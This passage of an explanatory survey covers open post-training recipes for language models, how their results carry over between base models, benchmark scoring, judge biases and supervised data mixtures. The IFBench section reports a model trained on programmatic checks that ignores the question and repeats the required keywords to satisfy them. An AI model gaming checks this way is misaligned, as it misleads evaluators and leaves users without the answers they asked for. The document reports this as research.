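# Open post-training recipes for language models, and whether their results carry over between base models

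## What a post-training recipe is, and what it means for one to carry over

Developers build a large language model in two phases. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. This yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards, and it turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and gives answers people prefer. A post-training recipe specifies the data, training objectives, settings and order of stages for this second phase in enough detail for someone else to repeat the run.

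Several groups have published such recipes since 2022. Each group developed its recipe on one or a few base models, but many users want to apply it to a different one. Whether the results carry over has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as carrying over.

### What post-training changes

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The first is Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta with 405 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers). It named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. The second is Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made by post-training the same base model. It gave Bush's name and the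 dates of his two terms, then stopped.

Both outputs contain the fact. The base model trained on web pages, and its version is a passable continuation of one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions.

Three kinds of training close most of that gap. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses to prompts. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and one as rejected, and makes chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes answers to problems such as school mathematics, and a program checks each answer and rewards only the correct ones. Training then makes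 the rewarded answers more likely.

Researchers disagree about how much of the finished model's ability comes from this training and how much was there already. Lambert favours what he calls the elicitation view, in which post-training draws out abilities that the base model already has. He compares it to a Formula 1 team that starts the year with a fixed chassis and spends the season improving everything around it. His evidence is OLMoE, a small Ai2 model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 between two versions, when Ai2 changed the post-training and left most of the pretraining alone. Lambert adds that a team gets more out of a base model as it learns that model's quirks. A recipe that is partly fitted to one model's quirks should probably work less well on another.

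*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a recipe from Amazon, puts more weight on the data. It calls SFT "a capability-building stage, not a warm-up", and its SFT stage used nine million examples. Ability that comes from the data should be easier to carry over to another base model, although one that already has it will gain less.

### Chat templates

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, so a chat template is used to turn a conversation into one. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter describes a typical template, which opens each message with a marker and the name of a role, adds the text, and closes with an end marker. The system role holds standing instructions from the developer, the user role holds the person's messages, and the assistant role holds the model's replies. After the last message, the template opens an empty assistant turn, and the model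 continues from there until it produces the end marker. The model is still continuing text, but post-training has made an answer the likely continuation.

Templates differ between recipes, so a team that moves a recipe to a new base model has to choose between the recipe's template and the model's native format, if it has one. Chang and colleagues kept the native chat format of their base, GLM-4.5-Air-Base. They also say that handling the template consistently from SFT through the later stages was one of the details that made their training work, and that reports rarely mention these details.

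### One recipe nearly whole

In October 2023, a team at Hugging Face released Zephyr, a model with a short recipe (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023, *Zephyr*). They started from Mistral 7B, a base model with seven billion parameters. For SFT, they used about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo, after correcting the capitalisation and filtering out stock disclaimers. They trained the final model for one pass through these dialogues, in batches of 512, with a peak learning rate (roughly, the size of each update) of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

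They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference tuning that trains the model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. GPT-4 rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. The top-rated response became the chosen one, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the rejected one. They trained for three passes over the pairs, in batches of 32, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a β of 0.1. β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to a frozen copy of its SFT checkpoint.

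The recipe mixes different kinds of things. The dialogues are data that anyone can train any model on. The learning rates are numbers that suited Mistral 7B. Picking the rejected response at random, instead of using the worst one, is a design decision that the team made to keep the pairs varied and make the task harder. There is no reason to expect all of these to carry over equally well.

### From InstructGPT to merged specialists

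The published line of post-training recipes begins with InstructGPT, OpenAI's model of March 2022. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 in three steps. They first used SFT on about 13,000 prompts. They then trained a reward model, a separate model that predicts which response people would prefer, on comparisons of responses to 33,000 prompts. Finally, they used reinforcement learning against that reward model on 31,000 prompts. Human raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

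A year later, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) showed that the supervised part could be cheap. The Stanford group used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 demonstrations from 175 human-written seeds and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on them, for under $600 in total. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) compared twelve open instruction datasets in a single chat format and found that none was best at everything. They combined seven of them to make the first Tülu.

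Zephyr added preference tuning without any human annotation. The following month, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied Zephyr's DPO settings to Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters, under the name Tülu 2. Open methods then largely stalled, according to Ai2's announcement of the next recipe in the series, *Tülu 3* (2024). *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 3.1 on a much larger data mixture and added RLVR after SFT and DPO. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) applied the same three kinds of training to Ai2's own base models. It produced a Think version that writes out its reasoning, an Instruct version that answers directly, and an RL-Zero version that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

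The structure of the leading recipes changed again in 2026. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) describes developers training many specialist models and merging them back into one. Rufus-Air, from September 2026, instead uses a single sequence of eight stages. Lambert's talk also reproduces figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis in which post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to an estimated 55% in late 2026.

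### How much the releases disclose

Developers can release a model's weights, training data, code, settings and evaluation, but few release all five. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues reported that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, had publicly available post-training data. Chang and colleagues still complain that post-training reports often read "more like a system card than like a reproducible recipe". A system card is a developer's summary of a model's tests and risks.

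Open-weight releases often include little besides the finished model. Alibaba released Qwen3 32B without its base model, so nobody outside the company can try a different recipe from the same starting point. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues released the checkpoint after every stage, the data for each kind of training, the code, the evaluation suite and the tools for removing test questions from training data, but the base model, Llama 3.1, is only open-weight. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released what they call the model flow, meaning every stage, checkpoint and data point from pretraining onwards.

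People commonly use "open" for all of these. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) defined open-source AI in October 2024, but a year later OSI's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* still described openness in AI as inconsistently understood. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) argues for fuller release in its title.

The base model's training data are the most troublesome omission when judging whether a recipe carries over. Ettinger and colleagues point out that these data may already include the test questions, and that spurious rewards can then raise the model's score as effectively as true ones. Such a gain comes from the base model and will not carry over with the recipe. An outsider without the pretraining data has trouble ruling it out.

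### Four claims in one phrase

Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the Tülu 3 recipe has worked on Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and SmolLM. The OLMo 2 technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), says the model needed significantly higher learning rates than the Llama 3.1 recipe specified. Both statements can be true, because "the recipe transfers" can mean at least four things.

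One meaning is that **the same data still help**, so a new base model improves when trained on them. This is the weakest meaning, and probably the one most people have in mind when they call a reuse successful. Even this can fail, because training data sometimes do harm. When Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B on SuperNI, a collection of language tasks with written instructions, its score on a set of hard reasoning problems fell from 39.3 to 4.5.

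A stronger claim is that **the same settings are still near the best**. Ivison and colleagues found, to their surprise, that Zephyr's DPO settings gave stable training and better chat scores at all three sizes of Llama 2. This shows that the settings worked, but only runs with other settings could show that they were near the best, and those runs take a lot of compute. For the SFT stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. They write that they have to search for the best settings for each base model.

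A team that accepts this drawback may still be counting on **the ranking of design choices staying the same**, so that the mixture, objective or stage order that worked best on one base model also works best on the next. Ettinger and colleagues relied on this when they developed the Olmo 3 recipe on models of seven billion parameters or fewer, then applied it to the larger model with new learning-rate searches. Chang and colleagues based their decision to train reasoning before instruction following on earlier experiments. On their own base model, instruction-following training did produce larger gains when it came after the reasoning stage.

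The remaining claim is that **the final gain is of similar size** across base models. It was not in Tülu 2, where the new data mixture beat the old one by an average of 13% at seven billion parameters and 1% at 70 billion. Ivison and colleagues suggest that data quality may matter less as models grow, but about two thirds of the smaller model's gain comes from a single toxicity test. On that test, the old mixture left the small model with a toxic-output rate of 39.9% and the large one with a rate of zero, so the new mixture could not improve the large model's score. Final scores can't be used in place of gains, because they also depend on the base model. When Wang and colleagues trained four base models of about seven billion parameters on the same mixture, the average scores afterwards ranged from 22.2 for OPT to 45.7 for LLaMA-2.

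An invented example shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. A team develops recipes A and B on base model P and then tries both on base model Q. The scores are benchmark averages out of 100.

| Run | Base model P | Base model Q |
|---|---|---|
| No post-training | 30 | 55 |
| Recipe A, settings chosen on P | 50 | 60 |
| Recipe B, settings chosen on P | 46 | 58 |
| Recipe A, settings chosen on Q | – | 64 |
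| Recipe B, settings chosen on Q | – | 67 |

The data help on Q, whichever recipe the team uses. Recipe A's gain shrinks from 20 points on P to 5 on Q, or to 9 with settings chosen for Q. The old settings are not near the best on Q, where they lower recipe A's score by 4 points and recipe B's by 9.

Copying settings from one base model to another can give a misleading ranking of recipes. With the copied settings, A beats B on both base models. When each recipe has settings that suit Q, B beats A by 3 points on Q, because the copied settings had hurt B more. A team that copied the settings and stopped after the third row would have wrongly reported that the ranking carried over.

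## How instruction-tuned models are scored

Researchers judge whether a recipe carries over by benchmark scores, which come from three kinds of test. Some give the model instructions and use a program to check whether it followed them. Others set problems with known answers, such as school mathematics. The third kind tests open-ended conversation, which has no answer key, so most developers use an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares responses.

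### Instructions that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known automatically scored test of instruction following. It covers 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a ban on commas. Each of its 541 prompts contains at least one such instruction.

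In an invented item of the same style, the model must write an email inviting a colleague to lunch, using no commas and ending with the exact phrase "See you at noon". It writes "Sure, here is the email:" on the first line, then a comma-free invitation that ends correctly. The program searches the response for commas and compares its last words with the phrase.

| Check | Strict marking | Loose marking |
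|---|---|---|
| No commas | Fail (comma after "Sure") | Pass |
| Required ending | Pass | Pass |
| Whole prompt | Fail | Pass |

Loose marking repeats each check on edited copies of the response, with the first line, the last line or the asterisks for bold and italics removed. A pass on any copy counts. This prevents harmless introductions from causing failures, but it can also hide real errors. For example, a response that is too long may pass once a line is removed. Scores also depend on whether they count prompts or individual instructions. Under strict marking, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions but got only 76.9% of the prompts entirely right. Tülu 3 reports loose scores by prompt and Rufus-Air strict ones, so their IFEval numbers are not directly comparable.

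The program does not check whether the email is any good. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, used checks of this kind as rewards in training. When they gave one model trained this way a problem about a flower shop's profits and a list of keywords to include, it ignored the problem and wrote the keywords in bold, over and over.

IFBench was built mainly out of concern that developers had begun to train on IFEval's 25 constraint types. It has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. In mid-2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench.

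A model can score very differently on the two tests. Chang and colleagues measured GLM-4.5-Air, the developer's own post-trained version of the base model they used for Rufus-Air, at 83.0 on IFEval and 33.6 on IFBench. IFBench is harder, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. A Mistral model they also list, with published scores of 84.0 and 48.0, does about as well as GLM-4.5-Air on the familiar constraints in IFEval but scores 14 points higher on the unfamiliar ones in IFBench.

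Rufus-Air scored 95.4 and 76.9. Pyatkin and colleagues had already released 29 more constraints for training by then, so a high IFBench score in 2026 is weaker evidence of general instruction following than it was in 2025. IFBench is also narrow. *LIFT* (2026) classes the benchmark's constraints as global, so they don't cover instructions that apply to only one part of a response.

### Problems with known answers

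The capability tests below recur in most post-training reports. The marking column gives the rules that Lambert and colleagues used for Tülu 3.

| Test | Content | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics in words | Last number in the response |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Final answer, found in any of three ways |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | Option chosen |
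| GPQA | Expert-written science questions | Option chosen |
| BigBench-Hard | Difficult reasoning problems | Exact match |
| DROP | Reading comprehension with counting and arithmetic | Overlap with the reference answer |
| HumanEval | Python functions to complete | Tests, with ten attempts allowed |

Scores on MATH depend partly on which answer formats are accepted. Models often solved a problem but wrote the answer in the wrong format, and accepting three formats instead of one raised some scores by up to 10 points.

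The wording of the prompt can matter even more. Lambert and colleagues tried two prompts for DeepMind Mathematics, a set of 56 categories of problem. The first was a list of worked examples in the style used for base models, and the second asked for reasoning and explained the answer format. Switching from the first to the second raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 20.0 to 39.4 but lowered an older Tülu 2 model built on the same base from 21.7 to 13.6, reversing their ranking. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, changing the prompt moved most scores by less than 4 points.

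The chat template used in training has a smaller effect. With five different templates and the same data, the average score ranged from 51.6 to 53.0.

### Chat tests and their judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. This result did much to make LLM judges acceptable.

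AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model and gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's response. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the win rate is easy to manipulate. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible and 22.9% when it was asked to be concise.

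They corrected for length by fitting a regression to the judge's preferences:

P(model wins) = logistic( θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψ · γ )

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. Δ is the difference in length between the two responses, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. γ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ adjusts the model's advantage for that difficulty. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the predicted probabilities over all the instructions, with Δ set to zero.

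With this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The corrected score can still be manipulated somewhat. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by asking it for responses of different lengths.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang et al., 2024) introduces Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that users had sent to Chatbot Arena. A judge model compares each response with a baseline's on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order swapped. Resampling these judgments gives a confidence interval for each model. Among 20 leading models, the intervals did not overlap for 87.4% of pairs, compared with 22.6% on MT-Bench. MT-Bench is therefore poorly suited to comparing two versions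 of a recipe, which usually differ less than two leading models do.

Chat tests and capability tests can also favour different DPO settings, so a team that tunes on one kind may lose on the other.

### What judges favour besides quality

A judge's verdict can depend on the order of the two responses. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four open-weight judges changed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the responses swapped places. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reported negligible position bias in five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. However, that test used pairs of identical responses, and Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that even judges with a strong position bias call those a tie. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie, which also discards some real preferences.

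Formatting had a much larger effect in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown (headings, bold type and lists) to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. A recipe that teaches a model to use more bullet points can therefore raise the model's score on a chat test without improving the content of its answers.

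Judge models also favour models from their own family. Awuni and colleagues found that a model received on average 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from other judges. For comparison, the median gap between adjacent models in AlpacaEval's top ten was 1.09 points. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the judges' preference for their own answers.

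This matters for recipes because so much of their training data comes from a teacher model, whose outputs other models learn from. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained copies of two base models on responses from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then used those three models as judges. When GPT-4o and Gemini judged each other's students against their own, each clearly favoured its own. The same comparison between GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no such bias. Tülu 3 took part of its SFT data from GPT-4o, and AlpacaEval's judge is GPT-4 Turbo, so a similar bias may have raised Tülu 3's chat score. The bias was largest for the smallest students, so using the same data on every base model does not cancel it.

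### Tülu 3's unseen tests

A team that makes hundreds of decisions using the same benchmarks will end up with a recipe that suits those benchmarks. To measure this effect, Lambert and colleagues split their tests into development tests, which they used to choose data, algorithms and settings, and unseen tests, whose scores they did not look at until the models were finished. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's results on one development test and one unseen test for each skill.

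| Skill | Development test | SFT → final | Unseen test | SFT → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | 65.9 → 68.2 | GPQA | 31.9 → 35.7 |
| Reasoning | BigBench-Hard | 67.9 → 66.0 | AGIEval | 56.2 → 59.3 |
| Mathematics | MATH | 31.5 → 43.7 | DeepMind Mathematics | 32.3 → 35.4 |
| Coding | HumanEval | 86.2 → 83.9 | BigCodeBench-Hard | 11.5 → 7.4 |
| Instructions | IFEval | 72.8 → 82.4 | IFEval-OOD | 17.6 → 24.3 |

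The later stages helped on average in both halves, but the gain in mathematics shrank from 12 points to 3. Lambert and colleagues attribute this mainly to formatting. MATH requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the model had learned to write LaTeX even where it caused marking errors.

The clearest overfitting was in instruction following. IFEval-OOD, a forerunner of IFBench, has 52 constraints that do not appear in IFEval. Adding synthetic SFT data that included examples of IFEval's 25 constraint types raised the IFEval score from 53.6 to 72.8 but left the IFEval-OOD score almost unchanged, at 17.6 compared with 18.0 before.

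The split also changes how Tülu 3 compares with its main rival, Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct. At 8B, Tülu 3 scored higher on the development average (65.1 to 62.9) but lower on the unseen average (34.2 to 36.4). The unseen average may understate Tülu 3's relative performance, because it includes no safety test, and safety was one of Tülu 3's strengths. Meta may also have used some of the "unseen" benchmarks during its own development.

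### Removing test questions from the training data

An unseen test is of little use if its questions are in the training data. Decontamination is the search for such questions and their removal. Lambert and colleagues worked as follows:

1. Compare each test question with the user's side of each training conversation.
2. Find every run of eight consecutive tokens (an 8-gram) that the two share, and mark the test tokens inside those runs.
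3. Count the question as leaked if one training example covers more than half of its tokens.
4. Count a training dataset as contaminated if it overlaps with more than 2% of the questions in any benchmark.
5. Remove the dataset. If it overlaps only with development tests and is too useful to lose, remove just the matching examples.

Suppose a test question reads "A baker sells 12 loaves each morning and 9 loaves each afternoon. How many loaves does she sell in 5 days?" A training example has the same text with 7 days instead of 5. If each word is one token, the shared eight-word runs cover the first 19 of the 21 words, so the question counts as leaked. A paraphrase about "a dozen loaves before noon" would share no eight-word run, so it would not be counted as leaked.

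Chang and colleagues found that an 8-gram search can miss many contaminated pairs. For mathematics and knowledge benchmarks, they added a search by meaning, in which a model turns each text into a list of numbers and similar texts get similar numbers. They then checked the closest matches by hand. The 8-gram search had found 26 contaminated pairs, and the second search found another 42. The 8-gram rule also wrongly flagged 11,874 examples for one coding benchmark because they shared standard testing code with a single task.

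In total, they removed 4,187 of about nine million SFT examples. Neither team could clean the base model's pretraining data, and leaked questions in that data may explain some of the gains from reinforcement learning.

### How large a difference has to be

Two runs of the same recipe differ if they use different random seeds, since the seed sets things like the order of the data. Lambert and colleagues repeated their SFT stage with several seeds. Five 8B runs averaged between 59.8 and 60.1 over twelve benchmarks, and three 70B runs scored 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. The team kept the best run at each size, which gives the published checkpoint a slight advantage over a model trained only once.

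The number of questions also limits precision. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.9 points for a score of 50% on IFBench's 300 prompts. If the two models' results are treated as independent, their scores must differ by about 8 points on IFBench, or 5 on IFEval at scores near 80%, to be significant at the usual 95% level. Comparing the models prompt by prompt can detect somewhat smaller differences. The fall from 11.5 to 7.4 on BigCodeBench-Hard is a difference of only six tasks out of 148.

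For 8B models, a difference of less than half a point in a twelve-benchmark average is probably noise. At 70B, a difference under about 3 points needs repeated runs to confirm. These thresholds come from a few SFT runs of one recipe, and preference tuning and reinforcement learning may add more noise. A lead on a chat test should also remain when the judge is unrelated to either model's teacher.

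## Building the supervised data mixture

Most published recipes begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The training objective for SFT is standard, so this stage differs between recipes mainly in its data. Published mixtures range from 1,000 to nine million examples, and researchers still disagree about how many a base model needs.

### Which tokens count in the loss

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the SFT loss for one example as

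L = −(1/|y|) · Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is the example response and |y| is the number of tokens in the response. P is the probability that the model gives to the next response token, given the prompt and the response so far. The sum runs over the response tokens. If a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is (0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11)/3, or 0.34. Training lowers the loss by making those tokens more likely.

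The prompt affects these probabilities, but the sum skips the prompt's own tokens. Without this step, called masking, the model would also learn to write users' questions. Chang and colleagues masked system messages, user turns and tool output in the Rufus-Air data, which left 27.0 billion of the 44.5 billion tokens unmasked.

The formula covers a single example, but each training step averages over a batch, which can be done in two ways. Suppose a batch contains a 10-token answer and a 990-token worked solution. Per-token averaging, which averages over all 1,000 tokens, gives the short answer 1% of the weight. Per-sequence averaging, which averages within each response first and then across the two responses, gives it 50%, so each of its tokens counts 99 times as much as a token of the solution. Per-token averaging therefore concentrates training on long reasoning and code, and switching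 to per-sequence averaging shifts much of that weight to short replies.

A team can accidentally change how much each token counts in the loss. When a batch does not fit in memory, the software usually processes it in parts and combines the results, a technique called gradient accumulation. If it averages the loss within each part first, a token's weight depends on how the batch was divided. Lambert and colleagues ran into this problem early in the Tülu 3 project, when models trained with their own code scored worse than models trained elsewhere. They fixed it by summing the token losses without dividing, which weights all tokens equally. They also had to adjust the learning rate, so copying their learning rate only makes sense with the same form of loss.

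### Tülu 3's mixture

Lambert and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 on the older Tülu 2 mixture and noted the skills where the resulting model lagged behind the best models. For each skill, they built a specialised mixture and trained a model on it, ignoring all other tests, to estimate the highest score they could expect. They then combined the specialised mixtures and kept adding, removing and shrinking datasets.

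The final mixture has 939,344 prompts, drawn from a pool of 23.3 million. A single collection of mathematics problems accounts for 22 million of the pool, but the mixture includes only 50,000 of them. Other public sources include WildChat (real conversations with chatbots), OpenAssistant (conversations written by volunteers) and FLAN v2 (a large compilation of older language-processing tasks). The mixture excludes ShareGPT, a popular collection of chatbot conversations, because the users had never agreed to have their conversations released or used for training.

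GPT-4o wrote new prompts for skills that the public data covered poorly. A language model asked to invent thousands of problems tends to repeat itself, so each request included a different persona from a set of about 250,000. For example, a request to create a coding problem might include the persona "A machine learning researcher focused on neural networks". Requests for instruction-following prompts also included one of 33 handwritten examples, which together covered the 25 constraint types in IFEval. The final mixture contains 284,919 persona prompts, or 30% of the total.

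They obtained and filtered the responses as follows:

1. Keep the existing response if a person or a leading model wrote it.
2. Generate a new response with GPT-4o if there was none, or if a weaker model had written it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the programs for the persona coding problems.
3. Write the responses by hand for 24 fixed prompts, and repeat each of these ten times.
4. Remove empty responses and any that mention a model or its developer.
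5. Remove test questions. This cut 11.3% of one mathematics dataset and 5.4% of WildChat.

The new mixture raised the average score over twelve tests from 48.3 to 60.1 at 8B and from 63.6 to 72.6 at 70B, compared with Llama 3 models trained on the Tülu 2 mixture.

### What each source contributed

To find out which data mattered, Lambert and colleagues removed one group at a time and retrained the 8B model. With the full mixture, the average was 60.1.

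| Data removed | Average | Largest loss | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 58.9 | AlpacaEval 12.4 → 7.5 | IFEval 72.8 → 70.1, safety 93.1 → 95.2 |
| Safety | 58.0 | Safety 93.1 → 74.7 | DROP 61.3 → 59.4, MATH 31.5 → 32.6 |
| Persona | 58.6 | IFEval 72.8 → 53.6 | MATH 31.5 → 30.1, GSM8K 76.2 → 76.8 |
| Mathematics | 58.2 | GSM8K 76.2 → 64.1 | MATH 31.5 → 23.5, IFEval 72.8 → 70.6 |

All four averages fell by more than the 0.3 points that separated repeated runs of the full mixture. In three cases, most of the fall came from the skill that the data targeted. The exception was WildChat, where AlpacaEval accounts for only about a third of the fall and most other tests also fell slightly.

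Removing the persona data lowered IFEval scores sharply, but that data used IFEval's own constraint types, so the result may overstate its value for instruction following in general. On mathematics, the persona data hardly seemed to matter. Lambert and colleagues write that GSM8K also fell without it, but by their own figures GSM8K rose by 0.6. Persona problems make up about two thirds of the mathematics data, and removing all of that data lowered GSM8K by 12 points, so the remaining public problems were probably enough to replace the persona ones. A removal test measures what a source adds to the rest of the mixture, so two overlapping sources can both look useless when each is removed alone.

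Removing data also shortens training. Mathematics makes up 36% of the examples, so a run without it takes proportionally fewer steps, and the shorter training may explain some of the small losses on unrelated tests.

### Dolci Instruct

Ai2 reused the Tülu 3 mixture for OLMo 2 with small changes. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports 939,104 prompts in the version for the 7B and 13B models and 866,138 in the version for the 1B and 32B models. Ettinger and colleagues built on the OLMo 2 data to make Dolci Instruct SFT, the 2,152,112-prompt mixture for Olmo 3 Instruct. The table groups the sources of both mixtures into common categories.

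| Category | Tülu 3 | Dolci Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and precise instructions | 147,000 (16%) | 446,000 (21%) |
| Mathematics | 334,000 (36%) | 270,000 (13%) |
| Code | 142,000 (15%) | 329,000 (15%) |
| Logic puzzles and checkable reasoning | – | 470,000 (22%) |
| Tool use | – | 228,000 (11%) |
| Science, tables and older language tasks | 105,000 (11%) | 199,000 (9%) |
| Safety | 111,000 (12%) | 110,000 (5%) |
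| Multilingual | 100,000 (11%) | 100,000 (5%) |

Much of the old mixture remains. The share of safety data, for example, fell by more than half only because the rest of the mixture grew. Ettinger and colleagues replaced responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

The tool-use data are new and come in two forms. In about 29,000 examples, an AI agent used real tools to search the web or the scientific literature. In another 200,000, a language model invented the whole exchange, including the user's request and the tool's output. The invented examples cover 42,600 different functions, compared with 11 in the real ones. But the real examples more often need several tool calls in a row (76% of the web-search examples, compared with 24% of the invented ones).

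Ettinger and colleagues tested their sources by adding data instead of removing it. They started with a base mix of 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 from one category at a time. WildChat raised the AlpacaEval score from 5.8 to 19.2, and mathematics data raised MATH from 6.6 to 14.2. Instruction-following data raised IFEval from 61.7 to 74.1 and GSM8K from 30.1 to 42.2, but lowered HumanEval from 23.2 to 14.6. Side effects this large did not appear in Tülu 3's removal tests, perhaps because the added data can make up half of such a small mixture.

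These experiments used OLMo 2, so the team assumed that a source that helped that model would also help Olmo 3, which had more mathematics and code in its pretraining data.

Ettinger and colleagues trained the base model on the reasoning examples for the Think version before training it on Dolci Instruct. In a test on an intermediate 7B checkpoint, this first stage raised the average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. A team that uses only the Instruct data is therefore unlikely to reach the published scores.

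### Rufus-Air's mixture, counted two ways

Chang and colleagues built a much larger mixture with much less new work by combining 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets. They did not write new responses or pay for human annotation. They also used no teacher model directly, but the public datasets contain outputs from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and several others.

Most of the work went into converting these datasets to one format. Chang and colleagues repaired broken reasoning tags and incomplete final turns, and dropped records with no usable response. They split long agent sessions so that each example ends with a completed response. Earlier turns remain as context, but without the assistant's reasoning.

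The table shows the mixture both by number of examples and by number of tokens that count in the loss. The last column is the ratio of the two.

| Category | Examples | Share of examples | Loss tokens | Share of loss tokens | Loss tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Agent | 3.57 million | 39.6% | 3.84 billion | 14.2% | 1,100 |
| General Chat | 1.60 million | 17.7% | 3.30 billion | 12.2% | 2,100 |
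| STEM | 1.36 million | 15.1% | 2.37 billion | 8.8% | 1,700 |
| Mathematics | 1.15 million | 12.7% | 7.96 billion | 29.4% | 6,900 |
| Code | 0.79 million | 8.8% | 4.25 billion | 15.7% | 5,400 |
| Coding Agent | 0.55 million | 6.1% | 5.32 billion | 19.7% | 9,700 |

The examples in Rufus-Air's mixture are mainly for agents that use tools, but mathematics is the largest category by tokens, with twice the share of General Agent. Rufus-Air's loss weights every token equally, so token shares better reflect how much each category contributed to training. If the loss were averaged per sequence, example shares would be more informative. A published mixture is therefore ambiguous unless it gives both sets of shares and the form of the loss.

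A team that copies the number of examples in each category can end up with a different mixture of loss tokens. If it replaced the General Agent data with sessions as long as the Coding Agent ones, General Agent would still be 39.6% of the examples, but its share of the loss tokens would rise from 14% to about 60%.

Ai2's data have the same problem on a larger scale. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the report on a later model in the Olmo series, lists 2.9 million examples for the Think version and 2.2 million for the Instruct version. The Think data have 14 times as many tokens as the Instruct data because the Think responses include long reasoning. The comparison of Tülu 3 with Dolci Instruct above is based on the number of prompts, so it does not measure the difference in training effort.

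Chang and colleagues did not remove sources one by one, so there is no evidence that these proportions are the best. The overall result was strong. Before any reinforcement learning, the model scored 57.8 on IFBench, compared with 33.6 for the developer's finished GLM-4.5-Air, but it scored lower on GPQA (68.2 versus 73.9).

### Are a thousand examples enough?

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA* that most of this data is unnecessary. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples totaling about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for creative writing, wrote 200 themselves, and added 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts were varied, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant.

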